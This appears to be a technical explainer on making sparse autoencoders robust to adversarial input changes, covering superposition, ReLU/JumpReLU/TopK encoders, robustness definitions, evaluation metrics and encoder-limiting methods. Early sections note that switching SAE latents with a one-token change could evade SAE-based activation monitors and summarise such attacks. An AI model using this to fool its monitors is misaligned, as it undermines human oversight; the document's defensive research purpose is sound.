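# Training sparse autoencoders to be robust to adversarial inputs

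## Sparse autoencoders and why small changes can switch their latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. The SAE converts a vector of that activity into a short list of active units, called latents, and rebuilds the vector from the list. Many latents respond to something recognizable, such as legal terms or apostrophes, so people read the list as a description of what the larger network is representing at that moment.

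An SAE is robust if its list of active latents stays stable when the input changes slightly and its content hardly changes. It is adversarially robust if the list stays stable even when someone chooses the small change to disrupt it. Standard SAE training doesn't ensure either property. This matters most when a decision depends on the latents. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes one such use, in which classifiers take as input the latents of an SAE trained on GPT-4o's activations. Anyone who could switch those latents by changing a word in a prompt could evade that kind of monitor.

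### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector of numbers for each token from layer to layer. The vector at a chosen layer is the activation, h. In GPT-2 small, an old model that many SAE studies still use, h has 768 entries. These entries mostly don't track one property of the text each. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from this problem, noting that single neurons tend to respond in several unrelated contexts.

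The leading explanation is superposition, meaning that the network stores more features (properties it keeps track of) than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks, where five sufficiently rare features shared a two-dimensional space, arranged as a pentagon. Under superposition, the activation is a weighted sum of directions, h = f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + …, where fⱼ is the strength of feature j and uⱼ is its direction. A space of m dimensions can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more than m features, some of their directions must overlap.

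Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, write out the consequence. Suppose a detector for feature i takes the dot product of h with some direction v. Leaving noise aside, it gets

v·h = (v·uᵢ) fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (v·uⱼ) fⱼ

The first term is the signal, and the sum is cross-talk from every other feature that is present and whose direction is not perpendicular to v.

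Their smallest example puts two features into one dimension, with h = f₁ − f₂ and each feature either 0 or 1. One detector outputs the positive part of h and the other outputs the positive part of −h. Both are correct whenever at most one feature is present. When both features are present, they cancel and both detectors output 0. If each feature is present independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², so the arrangement works well only when the features are rare.

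Overlaps between pairs of directions can be tiny and still add up to a large total. For n unit-length directions in m dimensions, a bound that Shi and colleagues give implies that one direction's squared cosines with all the others add up, on average, to at least (n − m)/m. For 12,288 directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, a modest size for an SAE, this minimum is 15. Most of this overlap is harmless because few features are present at once. But if 128 features are present at equal strength and their overlaps have random signs, the typical cross-talk in a single detector is still about 0.4 of one feature's strength.

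### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE tries to undo the sum and recover the strengths. It does so in two lines:

z = σ(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. The matrix W has one row wᵢ for each latent, so latent i has the pre-activation pᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ. The rule σ keeps some pre-activations in the code z and sets the rest to zero. The support is the set of latents with nonzero entries in z, and L0 is its average size over many inputs. The second line is the linear decoder. The columns of the dictionary D are called atoms, and atom i is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction ĥ. The vectors b and c are learned offsets.

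An SAE has far more latents than h has entries. Cunningham and colleagues forced W and D to be transposes of each other, so that the same direction detects a feature and reconstructs it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, initialized W and D as transposes but let training change them independently. Their largest SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations. In both versions, the encoder computes the latents in a single pass, which only approximates the sparse code that an optimizer would find for the same dictionary.

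Training minimizes the following quantity over a large sample of activations:

L(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S grows with the number or size of the active latents, and λ sets its weight, so a larger λ makes the code sparser but the reconstruction worse. The early choice for S was the L1 norm, the sum of the entries of z, which has a usable gradient. But the L1 norm penalizes the size of every active latent as well as the count, so the surviving values come out too small, an effect usually called shrinkage. S can instead count the active latents directly, but the count is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it without additional techniques.

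The training loss has no term for what a latent means, so latents are described only after training. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model reads text on which a latent is active and writes a description. It then predicts, from the description alone, how strongly the latent responds to other samples. The latent's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The test doesn't check whether the latent stays active when a text is changed, so a latent can score well and still turn off when someone rewords the sentence.

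### ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK

SAEs differ from one another mainly in σ.

- **ReLU** keeps every positive pre-activation and sets the negative ones to zero.
- **JumpReLU** gives each latent its own positive threshold θᵢ. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero.
- **TopK** keeps the k largest pre-activations, whatever their size, and zeroes the others.

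Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain the purpose of a threshold in *Jumping Ahead*. When a feature is absent, the pre-activation of its latent is low but often still above zero, so ReLU lets it through as a false positive. Lowering the offset b removes the false positives but also subtracts the same amount from the genuine values, whereas a threshold removes the false positives and leaves the genuine values unchanged. TopK also filters out low pre-activations, by keeping only the k largest. Because k fixes the number of active latents in advance, TopK needs no sparsity penalty, so Gao and colleagues train on reconstruction error and add only an auxiliary term to keep latents from dying.

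In their tests, TopK reconstructed better than ReLU at the same L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues later found JumpReLU as good as TopK or slightly better on Gemma 2 9B. All three rules remain in use. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) uses a TopK suite for GPT-2 small, a ReLU suite for Mistral-7B, and JumpReLU suites for Llama 3.1 8B and the Gemma 3 models.

A toy encoder shows the rules side by side. Let h = (0.90, 0.80), and let the encoder have four latents with unit-length directions and no offsets. The JumpReLU threshold is 0.85 for the third latent and 0.5 for the others. TopK keeps two latents.

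| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder direction | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Pre-activation | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| ReLU | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| JumpReLU | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |

For instance, the second pre-activation is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 1.20. JumpReLU and TopK produce the same support here. JumpReLU zeroes the third latent because its pre-activation is below its threshold, while TopK zeroes it because two other pre-activations are larger.

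### Where the formula lets small changes in

Adding a small change δ to h changes the pre-activations by Wδ, because the first step of the encoder is linear. The pre-activation of latent i changes by wᵢ·δ. A small change in h therefore makes a proportionally small change in every pre-activation, but applying σ may not keep the change proportional.

Adding δ = (−0.06, 0.06) to h, a change of about 7% of its length, makes the pre-activations 0.84, 1.19, 0.86 and 0.18. Under ReLU, the same four latents stay active and their values shift slightly. Under JumpReLU, the third latent crosses the 0.85 threshold and jumps from zero to 0.86. Under TopK, the third latent overtakes the first, which drops to zero even though its pre-activation fell by only 0.06. In Euclidean distance, the activation moves by 0.085, while the code moves by 0.12 under ReLU, 0.86 under JumpReLU and 1.24 under TopK.

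ReLU does well in that comparison partly because it uses lengths. A tiny push can also switch a ReLU latent on or off when it is close to zero. The latent's value barely changes, but anyone who reads only the support still sees a concept appear or disappear.

A weakness specific to TopK is that a latent can switch off because a different latent's activation rose. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the inputs that activate a given ReLU or JumpReLU latent lie on one side of a single flat boundary, while those that activate a TopK latent form a union of pyramids, because whether it activates depends on the other latents' values as well as its own. In the GPT-4o work, the researchers replaced TopK with a JumpReLU rule before classification to compute each latent independently of the others.

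**Overlapping directions** make this worse. If the toy encoder receives 1.2 units of direction 2 and nothing else, then h = (0.96, 0.72) and the pre-activations are 0.96, 1.20, 0.72 and 0. Latent 1 exceeds its threshold of 0.5 only because its direction overlaps with direction 2. A trained SAE has offsets and thresholds that screen out much of this cross-talk, but a change to any overlapping feature can still switch a weakly active latent on or off. A single well-chosen δ also moves many latents at once. For example, a push along direction 2 changes latent 1's pre-activation by 0.8 times as much as latent 2's, and latent 3's by 0.6 times as much.

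Values close to the cutoff are common in real SAEs. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and compared the codes of sentences with those of their paraphrases, after averaging the activations over each text. They grouped the active latents by how far each was above the cutoff. Paraphrasing turned off 94.1% of the latents in the group nearest the cutoff and 0.6% of those in the farthest group. One latent made the top 128 by only 0.022, in last place, and fell to rank 155 when the sentence was reworded.

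The crowding at the cutoff grows with k. At k = 32, about 10% of inputs had a gap of less than 0.01 between the weakest latent kept and the strongest one dropped. At k = 128, the share was 54%. Over the same range, reconstruction improved, but the chance that a rarely active latent would survive a paraphrase fell from 0.645 to 0.497. Huang and colleagues varied the number of latents separately, which made little difference. A developer who raises k to improve reconstruction therefore also tends to narrow the gap at the cutoff. These results probably understate what an adversary could achieve, because they come from ordinary paraphrases that weren't chosen to do damage.

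JumpReLU training does not keep pre-activations away from its thresholds either. *Jumping Ahead* derives the gradient on a threshold as the product of two factors: the average reconstruction benefit of activations exactly at the threshold, minus the penalty λ, and the density of pre-activations there. The threshold therefore settles where the average benefit equals λ. A higher density makes the threshold move faster, but does not steer it toward values where pre-activations are rarer.

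The SAE loss is computed separately for each activation, so no term compares the code z of h with the code z′ of h + δ. Accurate reconstruction constrains the difference between these codes only weakly. If the SAE reconstructs both activations accurately, D(z′ − z) must be close to δ, but D has many more columns than rows, so it maps many large differences to nearly zero. Two neighbouring activations can therefore have very different codes even when both have low loss.

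The sparsity penalty can even favor switching. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Chanin and colleagues in which feature 2 occurs only when feature 1 does, as "the word *short*" occurs only with "begins with s". The natural dictionary has one atom for each feature, so when both are present, two latents are active and the L1 penalty is 2. Another dictionary, with one atom for feature 1 alone and one for the pair, also reconstructs the input perfectly, but its penalty for the pair is only 1. With this second dictionary, adding feature 2 to the input turns latent 1 off even though feature 1 is still present. Researchers call this absorption. It occurs in Gemma 2 2B, where a latent for words beginning with S does not activate on "short" and a latent specific to that word activates instead.

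It is unsettled how much each of these causes contributes to instability in practice. Bolik and colleagues put adjectives in front of nouns, turning "shovel" into "yellow shovel", and checked which latents stayed active on the noun. Typically 20–60% of the original latents were no longer active, and the share rose as they added adjectives. Many of the lost latents had been active at earlier layers of the model. Around 80% of those now had pre-activations near zero, and few had strongly negative ones, so they seem to have slipped below a threshold. Adding an adjective changes the meaning, so this experiment is related to a robustness test but isn't one.

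Bolik and colleagues doubt that overlap between directions can explain losses this large. They also doubt that absorption is the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce it showed much the same pattern. On synthetic data built from known directions, sufficiently wide ReLU SAEs mostly kept the latents they should have when the researchers combined two features, so the encoder formula allows fragility but does not make it inevitable.

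### What one changed token does

Li, Srinivas, Bhalla and Lakkaraju tested adversarial changes to inputs directly in a May 2025 paper, revised in January 2026. They used pretrained SAEs for three open models: Gemma 2 2B (about 16,000 or 65,000 latents), Gemma 2 9B (about 16,000 or 131,000) and Llama 3 8B (about 131,000). The inputs came from four datasets covering harmful requests (AdvBench), news (AG News), film reviews (SST2), and sentences about art and science. They mainly measured overlap, the share of an input's strongest latents that remain among the strongest after the change.

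One token chosen to disturb the code cut the overlap with the original latents to roughly 20–30%. When the aim was to imitate an unrelated text, one token could nearly double the overlap with that text's latents. Attacks on individual latents switched over 60% of those selected, and about 90% when the aim was to turn an active latent off. The attacks consistently failed only at turning on the latents with the lowest values when there was no target text to imitate, probably because many of these latents are dead, meaning that no input activates them.

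The team tested whether the latents changed because the new token had changed the broad content represented in the models' activations. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, directly on those activations. Each probe detected one property, such as whether a prompt was harmful or a review positive, with at least 90% accuracy on the original texts. On the altered texts, the rate of missed detections rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, and by at most 2.3 in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. So h still contained the broad content even though most of the top latents had changed.

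However, a probe of this sort tracks only one property across a whole dataset, and h can change a lot in other directions without affecting it. The result therefore doesn't show how far the activation moved, or how much the encoder is responsible rather than the underlying language model. Li and colleagues attribute some of the variation between layers to the model, where a small change in input can produce a disproportionate change in activations.

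They also tested unoptimized changes by having a language model replace one word with a synonym in 50 different ways, then averaging the results. Between 66% and 73% of the top latents remained among the top. In both Gemma models, the larger dictionary did slightly worse than the smaller one. None of the individually selected latents switched. The team had picked these from among the most and least active latents, so they were probably far from any cutoff, which would fit what Huang and colleagues later found with paraphrases.

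Li and colleagues suggest dealing with such changes by denoising or post-processing the latents, and by using their own attacks to find unreliable latents and filter them out. They do not propose a way to train an SAE to resist the changes. They also point out that related tools, such as transcoders (which imitate a layer's computation rather than copying its activations), are, like SAEs, trained without a robustness objective and are likely to share the problem.

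## What counts as a robust latent

A training method can make an SAE more stable in three senses. The values in the code may change less, the support may stay the same, or a particular latent may stay on or off as it should. An SAE can pass one of these tests and fail the others, so calling it "robust" is unclear without naming the test.

### Three definitions

Let h be an activation with code z(h) and support S(h), and let ε be the perturbation radius. Each definition covers every change δ to h with Euclidean length at most ε.

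- The values are stable if ‖z(h + δ) − z(h)‖ ≤ τ for every such δ, where τ is a tolerance.
- The support is stable if S(h + δ) = S(h) for every such δ.
- A named latent i is stable if, for every such δ, it is active at h + δ exactly when it is active at h.

The right test depends on how the latents are used. Monitoring a single latent for harmful requests requires that latent to be stable, while reading the full list of active latents requires a stable support. A linear classifier that multiplies the code by weights v requires stable values. If the code changes by at most τ in norm, the classifier's score changes by at most ‖v‖τ.

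For the last two definitions, the largest safe radius is the margin, which is the size of the smallest change to h that switches a latent on or off. A pre-activation changes fastest when δ points along the encoder direction wᵢ, so the margin is |pᵢ|/‖wᵢ‖ for a ReLU latent and |pᵢ − θᵢ|/‖wᵢ‖ for a JumpReLU latent. Under TopK, a dropped latent j replaces a kept latent i once the change to h reaches size (pᵢ − pⱼ)/‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ in the worst-case direction, and the support's margin is the smallest such value over all pairs of kept and dropped latents.

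The definitions give different results for the toy encoder from the previous section, with h = (0.90, 0.80). The second row of the table uses the same ReLU encoder with its weights multiplied by 10 and the decoder's divided by 10.

| Encoder | Largest change in the code at ε = 0.08 | Smallest push that changes the support | Smallest push that switches latent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
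| ReLU, encoder × 10 | 1.13 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| JumpReLU | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 1.26 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

At a radius of 0.08 and a tolerance of 0.2, the plain ReLU encoder passes all three tests and TopK fails all three. The enlarged ReLU encoder has a stable support but unstable values. Under JumpReLU, latent 1 is stable, but the support and the values are not, because latent 3 can jump from zero to more than 0.85. If the radius grows to 0.12, the plain ReLU encoder's values remain stable, since its code still moves by at most 0.17. Its support is no longer stable, because latent 4 can now turn off.

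A stable support always makes every latent stable at the same radius. Under JumpReLU, stable values also guarantee a stable support if τ is below the smallest threshold, because a latent switching on or off changes the code by more than that threshold.

The words "every such δ" make these definitions much stricter than a test with random noise. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, if the encoder direction has unit length, a random δ of length ε typically changes a pre-activation by about ε/28, while a δ of the same length along that direction changes it by ε. So a latent can change little under almost all random noise and still fail the definition by a wide margin. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) searches for worst cases, but limits the number of changed tokens instead of the length of δ.

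### Results that look like robustness

SAE papers also use "stable" for dictionaries that agree across training runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 activations that differed only in their random initialization. For each latent in one SAE, they computed the share of the other 95 SAEs that had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average share was about 0.75. They call a latent stable if the share is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%.

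SAEs with more of this kind of stability often explain less variance. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and about 62 active latents had 81% stable latents and an explained variance of 0.833, while TopK SAEs with 64 active latents had 52% stable latents and an explained variance of 0.892. Raising k from 32 to 80 in the TopK SAEs increased explained variance from 0.862 to 0.902 but reduced the share of stable latents from 62% to 50%. JumpReLU had a somewhat better tradeoff, with 60% stable latents and an explained variance of 0.902, though it used 93 active latents.

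The trade-off isn't inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the atoms that reappeared most often. After brief training, its explained variance was close to that of an ordinary SAE. This method needs several training runs, and the result doesn't show that a single run could do as well. *Archetypal SAE*, which studies vision models, instead requires each atom to be a weighted average of data points. A slightly relaxed version reconstructs as well as the best alternatives.

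Agreement between seeds compares two dictionaries, whereas input robustness compares one encoder's codes at h and h + δ. A developer who always uses the same seed gets the same dictionary every time, but its latents can still be very close to their thresholds. Two SAEs can also have quite different atoms even though each one's code barely changes when its input changes slightly. The two properties may still share causes, since a larger k reduced agreement between seeds here, and Huang and colleagues found that it also puts more latents near the cutoff.

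**Probes under a change of data** measure a different kind of robustness, namely whether a classifier trained on latents still works when the data shifts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on SAE latents and tested them on eight shifted datasets. Some shifts changed the language of the text, and others replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

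Such shifts have no fixed radius, and a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether its latents switched. A probe that combines many latents can stay accurate when one of them changes. It can also fail while every latent is stable, if it relies on latents that have little to do with the task. Kantamneni and colleagues found some sign of this when they had a language model rank eight latents by relevance. On two datasets, keeping only the top-ranked latent improved the probe's AUC (the chance that it scores a positive example above a negative one) by 0.024 and 0.052. The better probing on shifted data reported for some training methods is therefore, at most, indirect evidence that their latents are robust.

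*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) found that replacing the activation at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction makes a language model's outputs harder to attack. This result doesn't show whether the latents stay the same.

### Useless encoders that pass

If every encoder offset is so negative that no realistic activation turns any latent on, the code is always zero and all three definitions hold as long as h stays in the realistic range. The reconstruction is then constant, so explained variance is at most zero. An encoder whose latents are always on also has a perfectly stable support, but that support carries no information.

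Partial versions of this failure are harder to spot. An attack might switch 100 of an SAE's 1,000 latents on or off. If a new training method kills half of the latents and leaves the rest as fragile as before, the same attack switches 50. The share that switch drops from 10% to 5% with no gain in robustness. Dividing by the number of latents active on the original input avoids the problem for latents that turn off. Latents that turn on need a separate count, because a concept falsely shown as present can mislead as much as a missing one.

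Dead latents can be very common. A ReLU latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input gets no gradient, so ordinary training can't revive it. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) found that TopK training on synthetic data built from strongly overlapping directions left over 95% of the dictionary dead at typical sparsity levels. A claim that such an SAE is robust would mean almost nothing.

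**Rescaling** is a subtler loophole. Take a ReLU SAE and replace W, b and D with aW, ab and D/a, where a is a small positive number. Every latent's value shrinks by the factor a and the decoder makes up for it:

(D/a)(a z) = Dz

The reconstruction is identical. The support is also the same on every input, because multiplying a pre-activation by a positive number doesn't change its sign. The margin |apᵢ|/‖awᵢ‖ equals the old one. But the encoder's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in the code to change in h, is multiplied by a. With a = 0.01, the encoder looks 100 times less sensitive by this measure, yet every attack that switched a latent before still switches it. The same rescaling works for JumpReLU if the thresholds shrink by the same factor, and for TopK because the ranking stays the same.

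Fixing the length of the atoms closes this loophole. Chaudhry and colleagues rescale each atom to a fixed length after every training step. Gerasimov and colleagues also normalize the atoms again at the end and adjust the encoder so that the output doesn't change. With unit-length atoms, shrinking the encoder also shrinks the reconstruction, which shows up as a loss in explained variance. For an SAE without normalized atoms, a fair comparison multiplies each latent's change by the length of its atom before adding up the changes, because Lipschitz constants compared without this step give little information about robustness.

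### When the code should change

A perfectly constant code would be useless, so a definition of robustness also needs a view on which changes are legitimate. The adjective experiment by Bolik and colleagues shows how hard this is to settle. They built 200 sequences, each adding up to five adjectives to a noun in the same short sentence, and collected the latents active on the noun's own tokens. The 20–60% loss reported in the previous section is their lost-latent rate:

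R = |S(noun) \ S(adjectives + noun)| / |S(noun)|

Bolik and colleagues expected the longer phrase to keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow", since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. This standard is sensible, but it means a good code should gain latents, so the test should be whether the new support contains S(noun), not whether the two are equal. A TopK SAE fails this test whenever a new latent becomes active on a given token, because k is fixed and an old latent must drop out.

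The lost latents also don't prove a failure of input robustness, since the adjective may have moved the activation at the noun a long way. Human judgment may not be the right guide to how much the code should change. Bolik and colleagues compared the overlap between supports with human ratings of how typical an item is of its category, such as a robin or a penguin as a bird. The correlations were around zero in most categories, and the overlaps followed the language model's own similarities more closely. If the model represents "shovel" very differently after "yellow", a faithful SAE should reflect that, even if the adjective looks trivial to a person.

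Defining the radius on h avoids having to judge meaning, but it limits ε. Suppose two activations are less than 2ε apart and the support is stable at both. Their midpoint is within ε of each, so it shares its support with both, and the two supports are therefore identical. If "shovel" and "yellow shovel" should have different supports, ε can be at most half the distance between their activations.

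The same argument applies to a chain of activations linking two inputs. If each step is shorter than 2ε and the support is stable at every activation in the chain, both inputs must have the same support, however different they are. An informative SAE will therefore usually have some inputs near a boundary where the support changes. The realistic goal is a stable support on a large share of inputs at a stated radius. A single average does not show how that share falls as the radius grows.

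For text, Tian, Tian and Hu (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025) offer a practical standard for when a latent should stay on. They showed a language model 15 snippets that activate a latent and asked it to write 10 new texts with the same property. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it activates. Among 1,347 latents with very high interpretability scores in one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

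Poorly generated texts don't seem to explain the misses. Blinded human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for actual examples. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider. The test measures sensitivity under ordinary variation, with no adversary and no limit on how far h moves, so a high score doesn't establish robustness. A low score still indicates a weakness, because a latent that misses ordinary examples of its concept is easy for an adversary to attack.

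### Measuring the cost

A method that makes latents more stable may make the SAE worse at everything else. The basic check is explained variance:

EV = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation. More active latents nearly always raise this value, as the TopK figures above show, so a comparison is only fair at the same L0. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of SAE evaluations, recommends training several SAEs with L0 values between 20 and 200, alongside comparable baselines. Comparing a single pair of SAEs can't show whether a method improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction or only moved along it.

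Another check replaces h with ĥ inside the language model and measures how well the model still predicts the next token. The score, called loss recovered, is 1 if the model predicts as well as with the original activation and 0 if it predicts as badly as with a vector of zeros. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports this score alongside explained variance and the share of live latents, those active on at least one token in the evaluation data. More latents count as live under that rule when the evaluation set is larger, so figures for dead latents are comparable only when they use the same rule and the same amount of data.

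Good reconstruction doesn't establish that the latents mean anything. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions much more common than others. Four types of SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and TopK recovered 43%. Evaluations therefore add several measures of what the latents are like:

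- **Automated interpretation** works much like the test that Cunningham and colleagues used, except that the language model predicts only whether a text activates the latent, not how strongly.
- **Sparse probing** picks the few latents that differ most between texts with and without a concept, and trains a classifier on those alone.
- **Feature absorption** tests look for general latents that more specific ones have silenced, as in the earlier "short" example.
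- **Monosemanticity scores** measure how similar the inputs that activate a latent are to each other.

These measures and reconstruction can rank SAEs differently. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, which train smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one, reconstructed slightly worse at a given sparsity but did much better on absorption. A robust SAE that loses a little explained variance might likewise have better latents, and we could detect that only with measures other than reconstruction.

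Those measures are not very sensitive, however. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretation and 0.69 on sparse probing, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. A robust SAE that scores only 0.03 below a standard one may therefore be much worse.

Noise makes small differences even harder to interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE. A difference in automated interpretation scores between two single runs had to reach about 0.016 to be reliable. For probing with one latent, the threshold was 0.035, or 0.004 in a newer version that used 113 datasets instead of 5. Chanin also trained four similar variants of an SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and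 four of those seven measured reconstruction. When a paper reports no loss of interpretability, its test often could not have detected one.

Monosemanticity scores need particular care. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced one that averages the similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images strongly activate the latent. When people chose the more coherent of two sets of images, they agreed with the score 79% of the time overall, but only 56% of the time when the sets' scores were within 0.1 of each other.

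The similarities come from a separate image model, and the choice of model affects the score. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found consistently higher scores with CLIP, which places all images fairly close together, than with DINOv3, which spreads them out. Their own score measures how much the sets of active latents overlap among the images that activate a given latent, so it needs no outside model.

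That score has two weaknesses as a measure of the downsides of robustness. A latent that no image activates scores zero, but the reported averages leave out zeros, so a method can raise its average by stopping incoherent latents from activating. The score is also computed from the code itself, so an encoder that gave identical codes to large, mixed groups of images would get a perfect score. Training that makes the codes of nearby inputs more similar pushes the encoder in that direction.

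## Limiting how sharply the encoder responds

The most direct way to stabilize the latents is to make the encoder less sensitive, so that a change of length ε in the activation can't change them by much. In a ReLU encoder, the weights alone determine an upper limit on how much the latents can change for a given ε.

### Bounds for a ReLU encoder

Adding δ to h changes latent i's pre-activation by wᵢ·δ, which is at most ‖wᵢ‖ε in size if δ has length ε or less. ReLU never enlarges a difference. Two positive pre-activations stay as far apart as they were, and replacing a negative one with zero can only bring them closer. So

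|zᵢ(h + δ) − zᵢ(h)| ≤ ‖wᵢ‖ε

The same argument works for all the latents together:

‖z(h + δ) − z(h)‖ ≤ ‖Wδ‖ ≤ ‖W‖ε

Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. For the toy encoder it is √2, which is why the largest change at ε = 0.08 in the earlier table is 0.11.

A tighter bound doesn't necessarily make the support more stable, because shrinking wᵢ usually shrinks the latent's pre-activation too, which leaves its margin unchanged.

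The bound for the whole code gets looser as the dictionary grows. If all n rows of W have unit length and h has m entries, ‖W‖ is at least √(n/m). With 16,384 latents and the 512 entries of an activation in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, that is 5.7. The code usually moves much less than this, since only active latents contribute. While the support stays the same, the code changes by W_Aδ, where W_A contains just the rows of the active latents. If s latents are active, their rows have unit length, and no two rows have a cosine similarity above μ in absolute value, then

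‖W_A‖ ≤ √(1 + (s − 1)μ)

For 64 active latents, this gives 1 if the rows are perpendicular and 8 if they all point the same way. A developer can therefore reduce sensitivity by shortening the rows or making them closer to perpendicular.

### Ways to impose a limit

Weight decay adds a multiple of Σ‖wᵢ‖² to the training loss, which shrinks the encoder rows but sets no maximum length. To set a maximum, the developer can rescale any row longer than a chosen cap after each training step. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) recommends a similar method, rescaling every encoder row to unit length on each forward pass, though its purpose is to make a latent's score a true cosine similarity rather than to make the SAE robust. Any limit on W also requires atoms of fixed length, because otherwise training can satisfy the limit by shrinking the encoder rows and lengthening the atoms to compensate.

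Spectral normalization divides W by ‖W‖, so the whole code can't move further than h does. *Deep Invertible Autoencoders for Dimensionality Reduction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies it to non-sparse autoencoders to stabilize training. The constraint is severe for an SAE with many more latents (n) than dimensions (m). The squared row lengths can add up to at most m, so 16,384 rows in 512 dimensions have a root-mean-square length of at most 0.18. With unit-length atoms, a latent whose row has that length and points along its atom recovers at most 18% of its feature's strength. The constraint is this strict because it allows for all the latents being active at once, though in practice a few dozen are. A looser cap of √(n/m) would at least allow unit-length rows.

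A developer can also directly penalize the encoder for exceeding a limit on how sharply it responds. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) does this for a classifier by adding Gaussian noise to each training input and penalizing the network when its internal representation moves by more than L times the size of the noise, where L is chosen by the developer. A larger L can improve accuracy but weakens the robustness guarantee. The same penalty would work on an SAE encoder, though random noise rarely points in the direction that changes the encoder's output most.

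**Near-orthogonality penalties** target overlap instead of length. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, split the latents into random groups of about 8,192 at each training step, find each atom's highest cosine similarity to another atom in its group, and penalize the average square of these values. Their baseline is BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that picks the largest pre-activations across a whole batch of inputs. With an L0 of 70, the results at layer 20 were:

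| | Explained variance | Cosine similarity to nearest atom | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.220 |
| Gemma 2 2B, OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3 8B, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.148 |
| Llama 3 8B, OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.070 |

Korznikov and colleagues measured automated interpretability scores at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found them about the same for both methods. By the usual measures, then, the penalty does little harm. Its effect on sensitivity is harder to estimate. The figures 0.354 and 0.112 are average overlaps between atoms, and the penalty doesn't apply to the encoder's rows, which can differ from the atoms. If the same figures were upper limits on the overlap between any two encoder rows, the bound on ‖W_A‖ for 70 active latents would fall from 5.0 to 3.0.

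In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) also left the encoder free to change. They penalized overlap between atoms while fine-tuning a TopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B on mathematics problems, then froze the decoder and fine-tuned the rest of the SAE and the language model around it. Accuracy on school mathematics problems didn't change significantly. When they swapped the latent for one first name with the latent for another, the new name appeared in the model's answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without a penalty. Edits to the code thus had their intended effect on the model more often, but an attack alters the code by changing the activation. Miller and colleagues leave open whether orthogonality makes models less vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

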